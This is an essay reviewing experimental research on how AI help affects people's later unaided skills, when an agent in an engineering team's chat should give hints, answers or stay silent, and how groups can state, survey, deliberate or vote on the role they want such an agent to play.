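This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that clearly beat the groups without bots. Its p-value of 0.015 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, though a test across all the conditions found a significant difference. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* gives some independent support for the mechanism. In networks without people, the agents needed some randomness to find a solution, but with too much they never settled.

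Shirado and Christakis also tried fixing the colours of three central positions to match a solution worked out in advance. These groups did not differ significantly from those with the 10% bots, though with only 20 groups per condition, this doesn't prove that the two kinds of help were equally good. The bots made it easier for people to abandon choices that were reasonable for each person but didn't work for the group. They can't have helped by supplying a solution, because they had access only to their neighbours' colours.

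People became less satisfied with their neighbours as the bots became more random, even though a little randomness helped them. The benefit persisted in another experiment where people knew they were playing with bots.

Agents can also help by changing who works with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, bots separated people from uncooperative members and helped cooperative people cluster together. This made the groups more cooperative.

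An agent in the engineers' chat could do something similar by asking one of the five to spend ten minutes on a theory other than the network. The agent wouldn't need to know the cause, and the other four would still be working on the most popular theory. The comparison has limits, because a wrong colour in the game lasts a few seconds and harms nobody, while a pointless search wastes an engineer's time. The engineers also all see the same messages, so they may be stuck because they agree with one another rather than because each sees only part of the problem.

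### When an agent is likely to help a team

The case for an agent joining is strongest when it has something the team lacks and the members can judge what it offers. Judging is easier when they know the task well, as in the bird experiment, or can easily test a suggestion. The engineers can restore the old setting on the test copy and see whether payments go through, rather than rely on their impression of the agent.

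AI helped less skilled people in some experiments and hurt their performance in others. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, people who rarely developed products did little better in pairs than alone, but they improved when they had AI, with or without a partner. The less skilled game players did worse with an automated teammate. One explanation is that the chatbot gave people information they could read at their own pace, while the game players had to adjust to the automated player's movements within seconds. The newcomer may therefore benefit from the agent's information about the logs but struggle if the agent changes the system during the search.

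An AI agent's participation is harder to justify when people need to coordinate closely, when the group wants varied ideas, or when another member already supplies what the agent would add. A stuck group may need only a small disruption, which the agent can provide without giving its own answer.

All of these experiments measured teams while they still had the AI, so they provide little evidence about what the members could do later without it. In many of the final proposals at Procter & Gamble, the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences, but this doesn't show that the members learned little, since people can learn from text they copy.

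## Experiments that take the help away

Researchers have to take an AI away from people to find out what they can do without it. In the usual design, one group practises with an AI and another without one, and then both take the same test with no AI. The difference between their scores shows how the help affected unaided performance, which is how well people do on later problems without the agent. This difference is also the nearest thing to a measurement of L, the gain from trying in the step-back inequality.

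### Fifteen minutes with an AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5, an AI model from OpenAI, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer immediately. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

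The second experiment began with three easy problems that everyone attempted alone. This time, people without the AI had a sidebar of worked examples, which also disappeared before the test. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with five questions for practice and three for the test.

In all three experiments, people did better with the AI while they had it. The table shows what happened on the three test problems.

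| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one between the skip rates in the second experiment.

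The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm because its exclusions left more of the weaker participants in the AI group. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone with the AI could solve three without knowing anything about fractions. This removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in the second experiment they used the pretest to decide whom to exclude. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap in solve rates fell from 17 points to 6.

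The smaller gap seems fairly robust. Among people who got all three pretest problems right, it was 7 points, though the paper's counts of people excluded and kept don't quite add up. In the reading experiment, removing the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups the same size reduced the gap from 13 points to 11.

A skipped fraction problem counted as wrong, so the extra skips could account for up to half of the 6-point gap. The fraction tests also included one problem that everyone had seen during practice. People without the AI had tried to work it out, and some of them may have remembered it.

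Participants took the test straight after the practice, and each session lasted about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone again later, so the gap might last for months or disappear within the hour. To explain the gap, they suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who don't work alone never find out what they can do. The experiments can't separate these explanations from each other, or from annoyance at losing a useful tool.

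At the end of the second experiment, people with the AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which suggests, but does not prove, that asking for answers hurt later performance while asking for hints did not.

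But people chose how to use the AI, and their choices seem to reflect differences between them. The 12% who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the test problems, while people who never had it solved 77%. Both groups practised without AI help, so the difference probably comes from the kind of person who ignores an AI that offers answers. People who ask for hints may be similar.

### Hints and answers in school mathematics

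A better test assigns people to different kinds of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, which covered around 15% of the semester's mathematics.

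One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university where several of the researchers work.

When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot. GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had tried to use the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch".

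This is stronger evidence for hints than the comparison in the fraction experiment, because the students didn't choose which chatbot they got. It is evidence that hints avoid most of the harm, but it doesn't show that they teach more than a textbook. The chatbot that gave hints also had input from teachers, which may have mattered as much as its refusal to give answers. Teachers could prepare that input because they knew the syllabus. The engineers' agent would have to write its own hints for a fault that nobody has seen before, and a bad hint could send five people in the wrong direction.

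### Programmers learning a new library

The experiment closest to the newcomer's situation is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In it, 52 programmers learned Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

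Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster on average, although all 26 of them finished the second task and four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

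The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin found a likely reason in recordings of the participants' screens. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of those errors occur when a programmer misunderstands how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning what the quiz tested.

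The researchers also sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
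| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand Trio scored about as well on the quiz as people who worked without it, or better. Those who handed the debugging to the AI took the longest and learned the least, so time spent on a task is a poor guide to how much someone is learning. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

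These groups are tiny (the 86% comes from two people), and the programmers sorted themselves into them. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts finished faster than every group except the one that delegated everything, which suggests that learning and speed don't always conflict.

In Shen and Tamkin's early trials on their first recruitment site, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. The researchers then changed sites and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, but secret use by either group could have distorted their results in either direction.

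### Experiments that found no harm

Some experiments have found no loss of learning, and at least one found a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2025 experiment by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays, but the researchers detected no difference in what people learned, how well they could apply it elsewhere, or how motivated they were. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The researchers also found that people with ChatGPT monitored their own work less.

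The same review describes a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took tests under supervision. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, whereas the second fraction experiment found a loss of 0.20. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to write text lost their gains when the researchers took it away.

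AI help does not always leave people worse off, and the average effect of having AI may not be very informative. In several studies, people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked for finished work. Only Bastani and colleagues assigned people to one kind of help or the other, so part of this pattern must come from differences between the people. But their result was in the same direction, plausibly because someone who asks what a setting does still has to work out whether it caused the fault.

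### What teachers found before AI

Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma", a term in the title of Koedinger and Aleven's 2007 article about software tutors. A tutor that helps too much does the learner's work, but one that helps too little leaves the learner stuck. Most of this research concerns individual learners, but a few experiments have studied help for groups.

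Dekker and Elshout-Mohr (2004), in *Teacher Interventions Aimed at Mathematical Level Raising during Collaborative Learning*, compared process help with content help, which they called product help. Thirty-five pupils aged 16 and 17 worked on geometry problems, mostly in groups of three, for two lessons of 65 minutes. One teacher gave content help through hints about the mathematics. The other gave process help by telling pupils to show each other their work, explain it and criticise it, and refused to discuss the mathematics. When one boy fell silent, that teacher only told him to think aloud.

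Pupils with process help improved from 11.9 to 14.5 out of 25, while those with content help improved from 12.2 to 13.1. The teacher giving process help made 21 remarks, compared with 73 from the teacher giving content help.

Recordings of two groups show how content help can go wrong. One group had nearly worked out how to find the centre of a rotation when the content teacher arrived. He assumed they understood more than they did, they couldn't follow him, and he eventually told them the method. They wrote down a correct answer. But one member, Stefan, took little part afterwards, making only 3 of the group's 35 remarks about rotation in the next lesson. On the final test he couldn't recognise a rotation, though he could at the start.

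The group with process help never found the centre of the rotation and moved on with the problem unfinished, but on the final test all three members could recognise and construct rotations. A group's answer is therefore a poor measure of what its members have learned. The engineers could finish with a perfect account of the fault even though only one of them understands it.

The experiment is small, and one of the researchers gave the process help herself, so her skill or enthusiasm could explain some of the difference. A follow-up, *Teacher help for conceptual level raising in mathematics* (Pijls, Dekker and Van Hout-Wolters, 2007), used two of a school's own teachers instead. They helped 52 pupils, who worked in pairs on probability problems for six to eight lessons. Pupils with process help improved from 9.4 to 13.5 out of 46, and those with content help from 9.2 to 15.1. The pupils with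 content help improved more, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Pijls and colleagues noticed that process help stopped working when neither member of a pair had any idea what to do. A teacher can't get pupils to explain their work to each other if they haven't done any. The process teacher encouraged them and told them to keep thinking, and many became frustrated. He later said he had wanted to give small hints, such as to use the previous task. These pupils were also in a less academic school track than those in the earlier experiment, and were less interested in investigating problems for themselves.

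The content teacher couldn't reach everyone at once, and some pupils explained the task to each other while they waited for him. An agent that answers the newcomer's question within a second removes that wait, so the other four engineers don't get the chance to explain anything. This could matter, because Oortwijn, Boekaerts and colleagues found in *Helping behaviour during cooperative learning and learning gains* that unrequested help between pupils predicted larger learning gains. Requested help predicted smaller gains, but perhaps only because struggling pupils ask for more help.

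### When struggle teaches and when it wastes time

Effort alone doesn't produce learning. The programmers learned from Trio's error messages because each one showed that a particular idea about the library was wrong. The pupils who had no ideas about probability were also struggling, but nothing they did showed them what to try next. An engineer who suspects the network can spend half an hour testing it and rule it out, but one who spends that time scrolling through logs with no theory may learn almost nothing.

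People can also struggle with something other than what they are meant to learn. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, only 60% of the programmers without AI finished both tasks, partly because they got stuck on ordinary Python details, such as how to format text. The researchers added hints about those details to the main experiment. About 85% of the programmers without AI then finished, and they still learned more about Trio than those with AI. In the payments chat, the agent could similarly tell the newcomer how to search the logs by time and let them decide which times to compare.

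Struggle is also more useful if an explanation follows it. Education researchers use the term "productive failure" for lessons in which people attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the method. The attempt shows them what they don't understand, and the teacher then explains it. This is a reason for an agent to step back only temporarily, and to explain the fault properly when it returns, even if the group has already found the cause.

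### From individuals to groups

The AI experiments tested individuals, not groups, and lasted between 15 minutes and a few weeks. Over years of working with an agent, small losses could add up, or people could gradually learn which work to keep for themselves. We can't tell which is more likely from a 6-point gap after 15 minutes.

Groups could be better protected than individuals against losing skills. If one of the five engineers can still find faults, that person can check the agent's work and teach the others. But group members can also free-ride, which a test of individuals can't reveal. If the agent steps back and the most experienced engineer finds the fault in four minutes, the team has solved its own problem, but the newcomer has had no practice. For the newcomer to practice, the other engineers would need to step back too.

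### Conditions for stepping back

These experiments support stepping back when people will need the skill again, they are close to a solution, failure would do little harm, and they can get help again later. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

A later test without AI matters only if people will have to work without AI or judge what it tells them. The newcomer faces a month of night duty, when the agent could be unavailable or wrong. The largest gap in the Trio experiment was in finding errors, a skill a team should be reluctant to lose if its members have to check an AI's work. But if the engineers are about to replace the payment software, nobody will need to know the old software's settings next month, and the agent might as well give the answer.

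The evidence that people must be within reach of a solution comes mainly from the pupils who got stuck on probability. Liu and colleagues' study also fits this condition. It excluded people who couldn't solve even simple problems, so its results apply to people who already had the basic skill. In a chat, the agent can look for signs of progress, such as new theories, tests that rule something out, or a question like the newcomer's that leads towards the cause. If the engineers stop producing these, the agent should offer a hint even if the fifteen minutes aren't up.

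The researchers designed the experiments to keep the stakes low. The fraction solvers lost no money for wrong answers, and the programmers got a flat fee. These experiments therefore support practice on the test copy or in a later review, but not while customers can't pay.

The people who practised without AI still had other help. In the fraction experiments, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution straight away. The Turkish students had their textbooks, and the programmers had instructions and a search engine. They benefited from having to make an attempt before getting an answer, or from having to put the answer together themselves. None of these experiments tested what happens when an agent leaves the chat and never explains the fault.

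An agent can use the four conditions to predict whether practice will be worthwhile, but it still shouldn't refuse an answer that the engineers have asked for, because that would be paternalistic. The engineers can also use the conditions when they set a rule for the agent.

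## Ways to ask a group what part it wants an agent to play

Once the engineers have decided when practice is worth a delay, they still have to tell the agent. The agent can ask one person a question that takes ten seconds to answer, or its developers can organise a discussion among hundreds of people. The table lists six methods, roughly from least to most effort.

| Method | What people have to decide | Who answers | When the answer expires | How it fails |
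|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the moment | Whether they want the agent's answer now | Whoever replies first | When the group moves to another problem | One reply counts for everyone, and the question is itself a small hint |
| Adjustable controls | How readily, where and at what length the agent speaks | Whoever opens the settings | When someone changes them | Many people never open the settings, or misread them |
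| Standing rule | What the agent should do in situations the group expects | All the members, at the start | On a review date, or when the members or their goals change | A case comes up that nobody foresaw |
| Written policy | What any agent must do before it acts | The people who run the project | When they revise it | The agent doesn't read it, or it is out of date |
| Survey | How much help each member wants with each task | Everyone who responds | When the work or the technology changes | Averages hide disagreement, and some people don't answer honestly |
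| Structured deliberation | What they would accept after hearing evidence and each other's views | Everyone, or a representative sample | When the evidence changes | It takes a lot of time, and whoever drafts the conclusions can steer them |

The method that takes the least time to use once may not take the least time overall. Suppose a question in the moment takes a minute of each engineer's concentration, and agreeing on a standing rule takes each of them 12 minutes. The team breaks even once the rule has saved 12 questions. A team that has two faults a year might as well let the agent ask each time.

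A standing rule can also include conditions, as in "tell us at once if customers are affected". Houde and colleagues gave their participants settings that could make an agent speak more or less often, but participants couldn't use them to give an instruction like this.

A group can also use a written policy to tell agents and people it has never met what part it wants an agent to play. The maintainers of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, have one for contributions from AI. Nobody is there to explain the policy when an agent reads it, so the wording has to be clear on its own.

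### An opening interview for the engineers

To agree on a standing rule, the five engineers could each answer a few questions privately before seeing what the others wrote. The first four are about their goals:

1. Which faults does the team need to fix as fast as possible, no matter who finds the cause?
2. What do you want to be able to do without the agent in three months' time?
3. Which parts of the work would you be glad never to do again?
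4. Who will have to explain or maintain the repairs?

The other five are about the agent's part:

5. If the agent thinks it knows the cause and no customer is affected, should it stay silent, give a hint or give the answer?
6. How long should it wait first, and should it say that it has a possible cause?
7. Can one person ask for the answer on behalf of everyone?
8. Can the agent answer you privately?
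9. When should it ask these questions again?

People write down their goals first because, if they start with the agent's part, they may just describe the last agent that annoyed them. Someone who has just written that they want to handle night duty alone has a reason to hesitate before asking the agent for every answer. The goals also help in cases the other questions don't cover. For example, if a fault affects only the shop's internal reports, the agent can check whether anyone listed reports among the urgent faults.

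The agent could then combine the replies into a draft rule for the engineers to correct. The draft might have the agent give its answer at once if a real customer's payment fails. On the test copy, the agent would wait fifteen minutes before giving a hint, and anyone could ask for the full answer in the chat. The rule would end when the newcomer finishes the month of night duty, and the agent would then repeat the interview.

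### Letting a language model write the questions

A fixed list can't follow up on an unexpected reply. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model write each question after reading the person's earlier answers. They called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and tried three kinds of question:

- An invented case for the person to judge. For the engineers, this might be: "The test copy has been down for twenty minutes and only the newcomer is online. Should the agent give a hint?"
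- A yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent should ever interrupt someone who is running a test.
- An open question, such as what they want to be able to do without the agent.

The researchers gave 388 people five minutes each to explain their views using one of several methods. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered the model's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, rated examples. GPT-4 then used these responses to predict each person's judgements of new cases, and the researchers scored it by the probability it had given to the person's actual answer.

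The model's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, although the experiment was too small to establish a difference on the moral topic. Participants found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph.

Asking about particular cases helps because people often can't state their preferences in general terms. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Similarly, an engineer might tell the agent never to interrupt, but want it to interrupt when a colleague is about to delete the only copy of a log.

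Li and colleagues did not ask people what part the model should play, and each participant spoke only for themselves. Later research has looked at when an agent should stop asking questions. Dong and colleagues, for example, tested their rule for this, but on tasks unrelated to the agent's own role.

The engineers could run such a test themselves. The agent would describe twenty past faults and predict, from the interview, whether each engineer would have wanted silence, a hint or the answer. Each engineer would then mark what they would have wanted. If the agent predicted well for four of them and badly for the fifth, it would need to ask the fifth more questions. Even good predictions would show only that the agent knows what the engineers would choose, which may differ from what would help them.

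### Wikipedia's permission system for bots

Wikipedia's editors have long had a process for deciding what software may do on the site. The English-language site's bot policy requires approval for almost all bots, which are programs that edit pages automatically. The person who runs the bot posts a public request that describes its task, how often it would run and how closely someone would supervise it. Any editor can comment. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually allow a short trial with a limited number of edits, which people can inspect before the group decides.

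Approval covers only the task in the request, so the operator needs a new approval for a substantially different task. The operator remains responsible for whatever the bot does. If the bot malfunctions, an administrator can block it without waiting for a discussion.

Editors do more than state a preference here, because they see what the bot does before they decide. The engineers could use a small version of this process. If the agent's operator wanted it to restart the test copy without asking, the team could watch it do so three times and then decide. Any engineer could stop the agent, and permission to restart the test copy wouldn't extend to the live system.

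An open request can fail if the people it affects never see it. The process also suits tasks whose results people can check, such as correcting links. The policy requires bots to be useful and harmless and to do only what editors broadly support. These requirements mainly concern the encyclopedia and don't cover what someone might have learned by making the edits by hand.

### What workers told a survey

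Surveys can reach people who would never comment on a public request. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 workers in the United States about 844 tasks that they do on computers, in 104 occupations. The researchers introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much human involvement a task needs:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone |
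| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best |
| H3 | The person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement |

Experts on AI agents rated the same tasks by what was feasible in early 2025. Workers and experts agreed on the level for 27% of the tasks. For another 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose H3 most often.

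Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively" and interpreted the answers as the level of involvement workers want. But a worker might believe that an agent needs constant supervision and wish that it didn't, or think the agent could manage alone but want to keep the task anyway. Part of the gap between workers and experts could therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do. About 28% of workers expressed worries or negative feelings when describing how they might use AI, and 45% of those mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or abilities.

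A separate question, closer to a preference, was how much workers would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do the task completely. The average answer was positive for 46% of the tasks, even after workers had considered whether they enjoyed the task and might lose their jobs. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

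A survey of the engineers should include these two questions separately. The newcomer may need a lot of help to find a fault and still want to do most of the work. The team would also need to repeat the survey fairly often, because an answer about what an agent can handle may be wrong after the agent's next update.

### Drafting a statement the group can accept

A survey collects the opinions people already have, while deliberation gives them a chance to change their minds. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI mediator for this purpose. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding through communication. It works in four steps:

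1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predictions as if it were counting votes in an election.
3. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements. The members rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

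The process takes about 15 minutes for each question. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI statements at more than 56%, so a large minority did not. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

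The engineers could use this procedure to write their standing rule. The round of criticism would probably be the most useful part, because everyone might accept the wording "the agent should support learning where appropriate" until someone asks who decides what is appropriate.

But seeking agreement can hide a conflict that the group needs to face. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to each other. If four engineers want the newcomer to practise and the newcomer wants the answers, a carefully worded compromise could hide that disagreement.

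A mediator can also influence the decision. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three discuss how to divide a real donation budget among charities. In the larger of two experiments, which had 675 participants, every group held three five-minute discussions. One had no facilitator, and the other two had AI facilitators that either summarised the discussion or looked for problems such as agreeing too early. Across both experiments, AI facilitators shifted the amounts that groups gave to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. An agent that drafts the rules for its own role could similarly influence the group's choice, so the engineers or someone else should write the options.

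Researchers have since tried to make deliberation take less time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people using an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. It would be odd to use these representatives to settle how much an agent should do for the engineers, because another AI system would first have to guess what the engineers think about it. Some people may also reject AI mediation altogether, since certain groups are much less willing than others to accept it, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

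Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments discussed social and political issues, not the mediator's own role. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum that used a different method and came closer to that topic. After reading balanced information and questioning experts, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them with safeguards such as a person's approval before the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about their norms instead of assuming them.

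Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a summary by one of the companies involved, adds that people preferred to tell an agent about their culture rather than have it guess from their location or language. This supports asking the engineers what they want, but the forum was about agents in general, so it can't show what one team wants from an agent that already knows the answer. Mathematicians have held their own consultation about AI systems that solve open problems, which is closer to the engineers' situation.

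### When five members want three different things

Suppose the engineers still disagree about what the agent should do when it has a likely cause and no customer is affected. They rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Silence | Hints | Answers |
| Two | Answers | Hints | Silence |
| One | Hints | Answers | Silence |

In head-to-head votes, hints beat both silence and answers by three to two. But only one member ranks hints first, so if the agent counts only first choices, hints come last, and silence and answers tie with two votes each.

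If a coin toss breaks the tie, the fifth member has a 50% chance of getting silence, their least favourite option. By claiming to want answers most, that member can make answers win by three votes to two. The agent would then believe that three engineers want answers most, when only two do.

A different voting rule gives someone else a reason to misreport. Suppose the agent eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. It eliminates hints, the fifth member's vote moves to answers, and answers win. But if one of the members who want silence had ranked hints first, the agent would have eliminated silence instead, and hints would have beaten answers, an outcome that member prefers to answers winning.

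No way of counting votes removes this problem completely. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) recounts how Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. This doesn't imply that people will lie. Gibbard's theorem also covers other processes in which people's actions determine a joint decision.

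Tessler and colleagues note that adding up scores for how strongly people feel may favour anyone who exaggerates. It also means treating one person's strength of feeling as comparable with another's.

### When the agent learns by watching

People can also mislead an agent that watches them instead of asking what they want. Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's theorem to multi-principal assistance games, in which one agent serves several people and learns their preferences from their actions. The agent tries to do well by the whole group, for example by maximising the total of everyone's payoffs, but each person cares about their own payoff and so may act as though they want something more than they really do.

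In a simulation with two people on a small grid, the first person's preferences determined whether the second did best by behaving honestly or by misleading the agent. An engineer who wants the agent to give answers could similarly stop searching and complain that the fault is impossible to find. An agent that looks for signs of progress would then give the answer sooner.

In a later paper, Fickinger and colleagues showed that people have less reason to pretend when they bear the consequences of their own choices. Suppose the fifth engineer values hints at 10, answers at 6 and silence at 0. An honest vote leads to the coin toss, worth 3 on average, and a false vote for answers is worth 6, so the engineer gains 3 by lying.

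Now suppose each engineer first works alone for a trial period, with the agent set to the option they say they prefer, and the trial matters as much to them as the group's later decision. An honest engineer gets 10 from the trial and 3 from the vote, or 13 in total. One who falsely claims to want answers gets 6 from each, or 12, so honesty is now slightly better. With these values, honesty does at least as well as lying if the trial matters at least three-quarters as much as the group's decision.

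The paper includes a general version of this result. If payoffs are whole numbers no greater than M, nobody can gain by misleading the agent when their own work counts more than M times as much as what the agent does afterwards. A false choice lowers the payoff from their own work by at least 1, which is multiplied by that weight, and they can't gain more than M from the agent in return. A smaller weight can still reduce manipulation. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that allowed manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when people's own work counted as much as the outcome of the vote.

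The engineers may not need any of this, because their options have a natural order from least help to most, and each engineer likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Fickinger and colleagues mention such "single-peaked" preferences as an exception to the theorem. The agent can put the five first choices in order (silence, silence, hints, answers, answers) and pick the middle one, which is hints. Nobody can get a result they prefer by lying. For example, a member who wants silence could only move the middle towards more help by naming a different option.

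This stops working if someone finds hints irritating and prefers either the answer or silence. Suppose the two engineers who want answers rank hints last. Silence now beats hints by four votes to one, hints beat answers by three to two, and answers beat silence by three to two, so whichever option the agent picks, a majority would prefer another. The agent should therefore ask for full rankings, because it can't detect this from first choices alone. The engineers could also decide case by case, choosing hints for the test copy but answers for problems that affect internal reports.

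### Wanting help and benefiting from it

If all five engineers honestly say in the interview that the agent should name the cause of every fault, the agent has their permission to do so. Their answers are much weaker evidence of whether they will be better off for it in a year.

A stated preference is strong evidence of permission because permission depends on what people agree to. If they understand the choice and are free to refuse, their agreement is most of what the agent needs. A stated preference is weaker evidence of benefit, which depends on what happens later and which the engineers can misjudge. They notice the half hour the agent saves them today, but they can't tell what they would have learned in that time.

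The help people want from an AI can differ from the help that serves them later. In the fraction and Turkish school experiments, many people used an AI for answers when they could, and on average those with an AI that gave answers did worse once it was gone.

Groups can also misjudge how an agent affected their discussion. Participants in the experiments by Parisi and colleagues consistently preferred to have an AI facilitator, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and the groups reached no more agreement than they did without a facilitator. The facilitators may still have helped by making the five-minute discussions more pleasant.

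None of this makes the agent a better judge than the engineers. An engineer who is about to change jobs may have good reasons to want the answer, and no test of fault-finding would reflect them. People can also mistakenly ask for too little help. If an earlier agent interrupted them badly, they may ask the next one to stay silent and miss help that would have taught them something.

So if the engineers want answers, the agent should give them, and then help the engineers find out how the answers affect their skills. For instance, they could work with answers for one month and hints for another, and each try a practice fault alone at the end of each month. With only five people and two practice faults, they could detect only a large difference, and whatever they learned in the first month would carry over into the second. Still, an engineer who finds the practice fault surprisingly hard has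 better grounds for choosing than one who has only ever worked with the agent. The engineers can still choose answers after seeing the results.

If the engineers tell the agent to stay out of a discussion, it doesn't have permission to join, however useful it would be, apart from any exception for urgent harm. If it has evidence that its help would teach them something, it has a reason to ask again at the next review, but not to speak without permission.

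### People whose answers are missing

A group can seem to agree because some members haven't said anything. When an agent asks in public, people may go along with the group, and Jannach and colleagues note that they may also choose what they think will please the others. Making the answers anonymous could reduce the pressure, but it could also make people trust the process less. In a team of five, members could probably still guess who wrote what.

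A reasonable compromise is for the engineers to answer privately and see only the totals. The agent should also report how many people answered, since the participants in the charity experiments felt included even though participation was no more equal. Telling the team "Three of you want hints and two haven't replied" gives them a reason to wait. The agent shouldn't count the two as votes for hints. If they never reply, it should prefer an option the group can change later, such as a hint, because it can still give the answer afterward but can't make the engineers forget an answer they have read.

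The team lead can decide what the agent may access, who is on call and how much paid time the team can spend on practice. But the lead can't report what the newcomer wants, and may have a reason to misjudge it if senior managers assess the team by how fast it repairs faults. So an agent that has the lead's approval still needs to ask the other four members.

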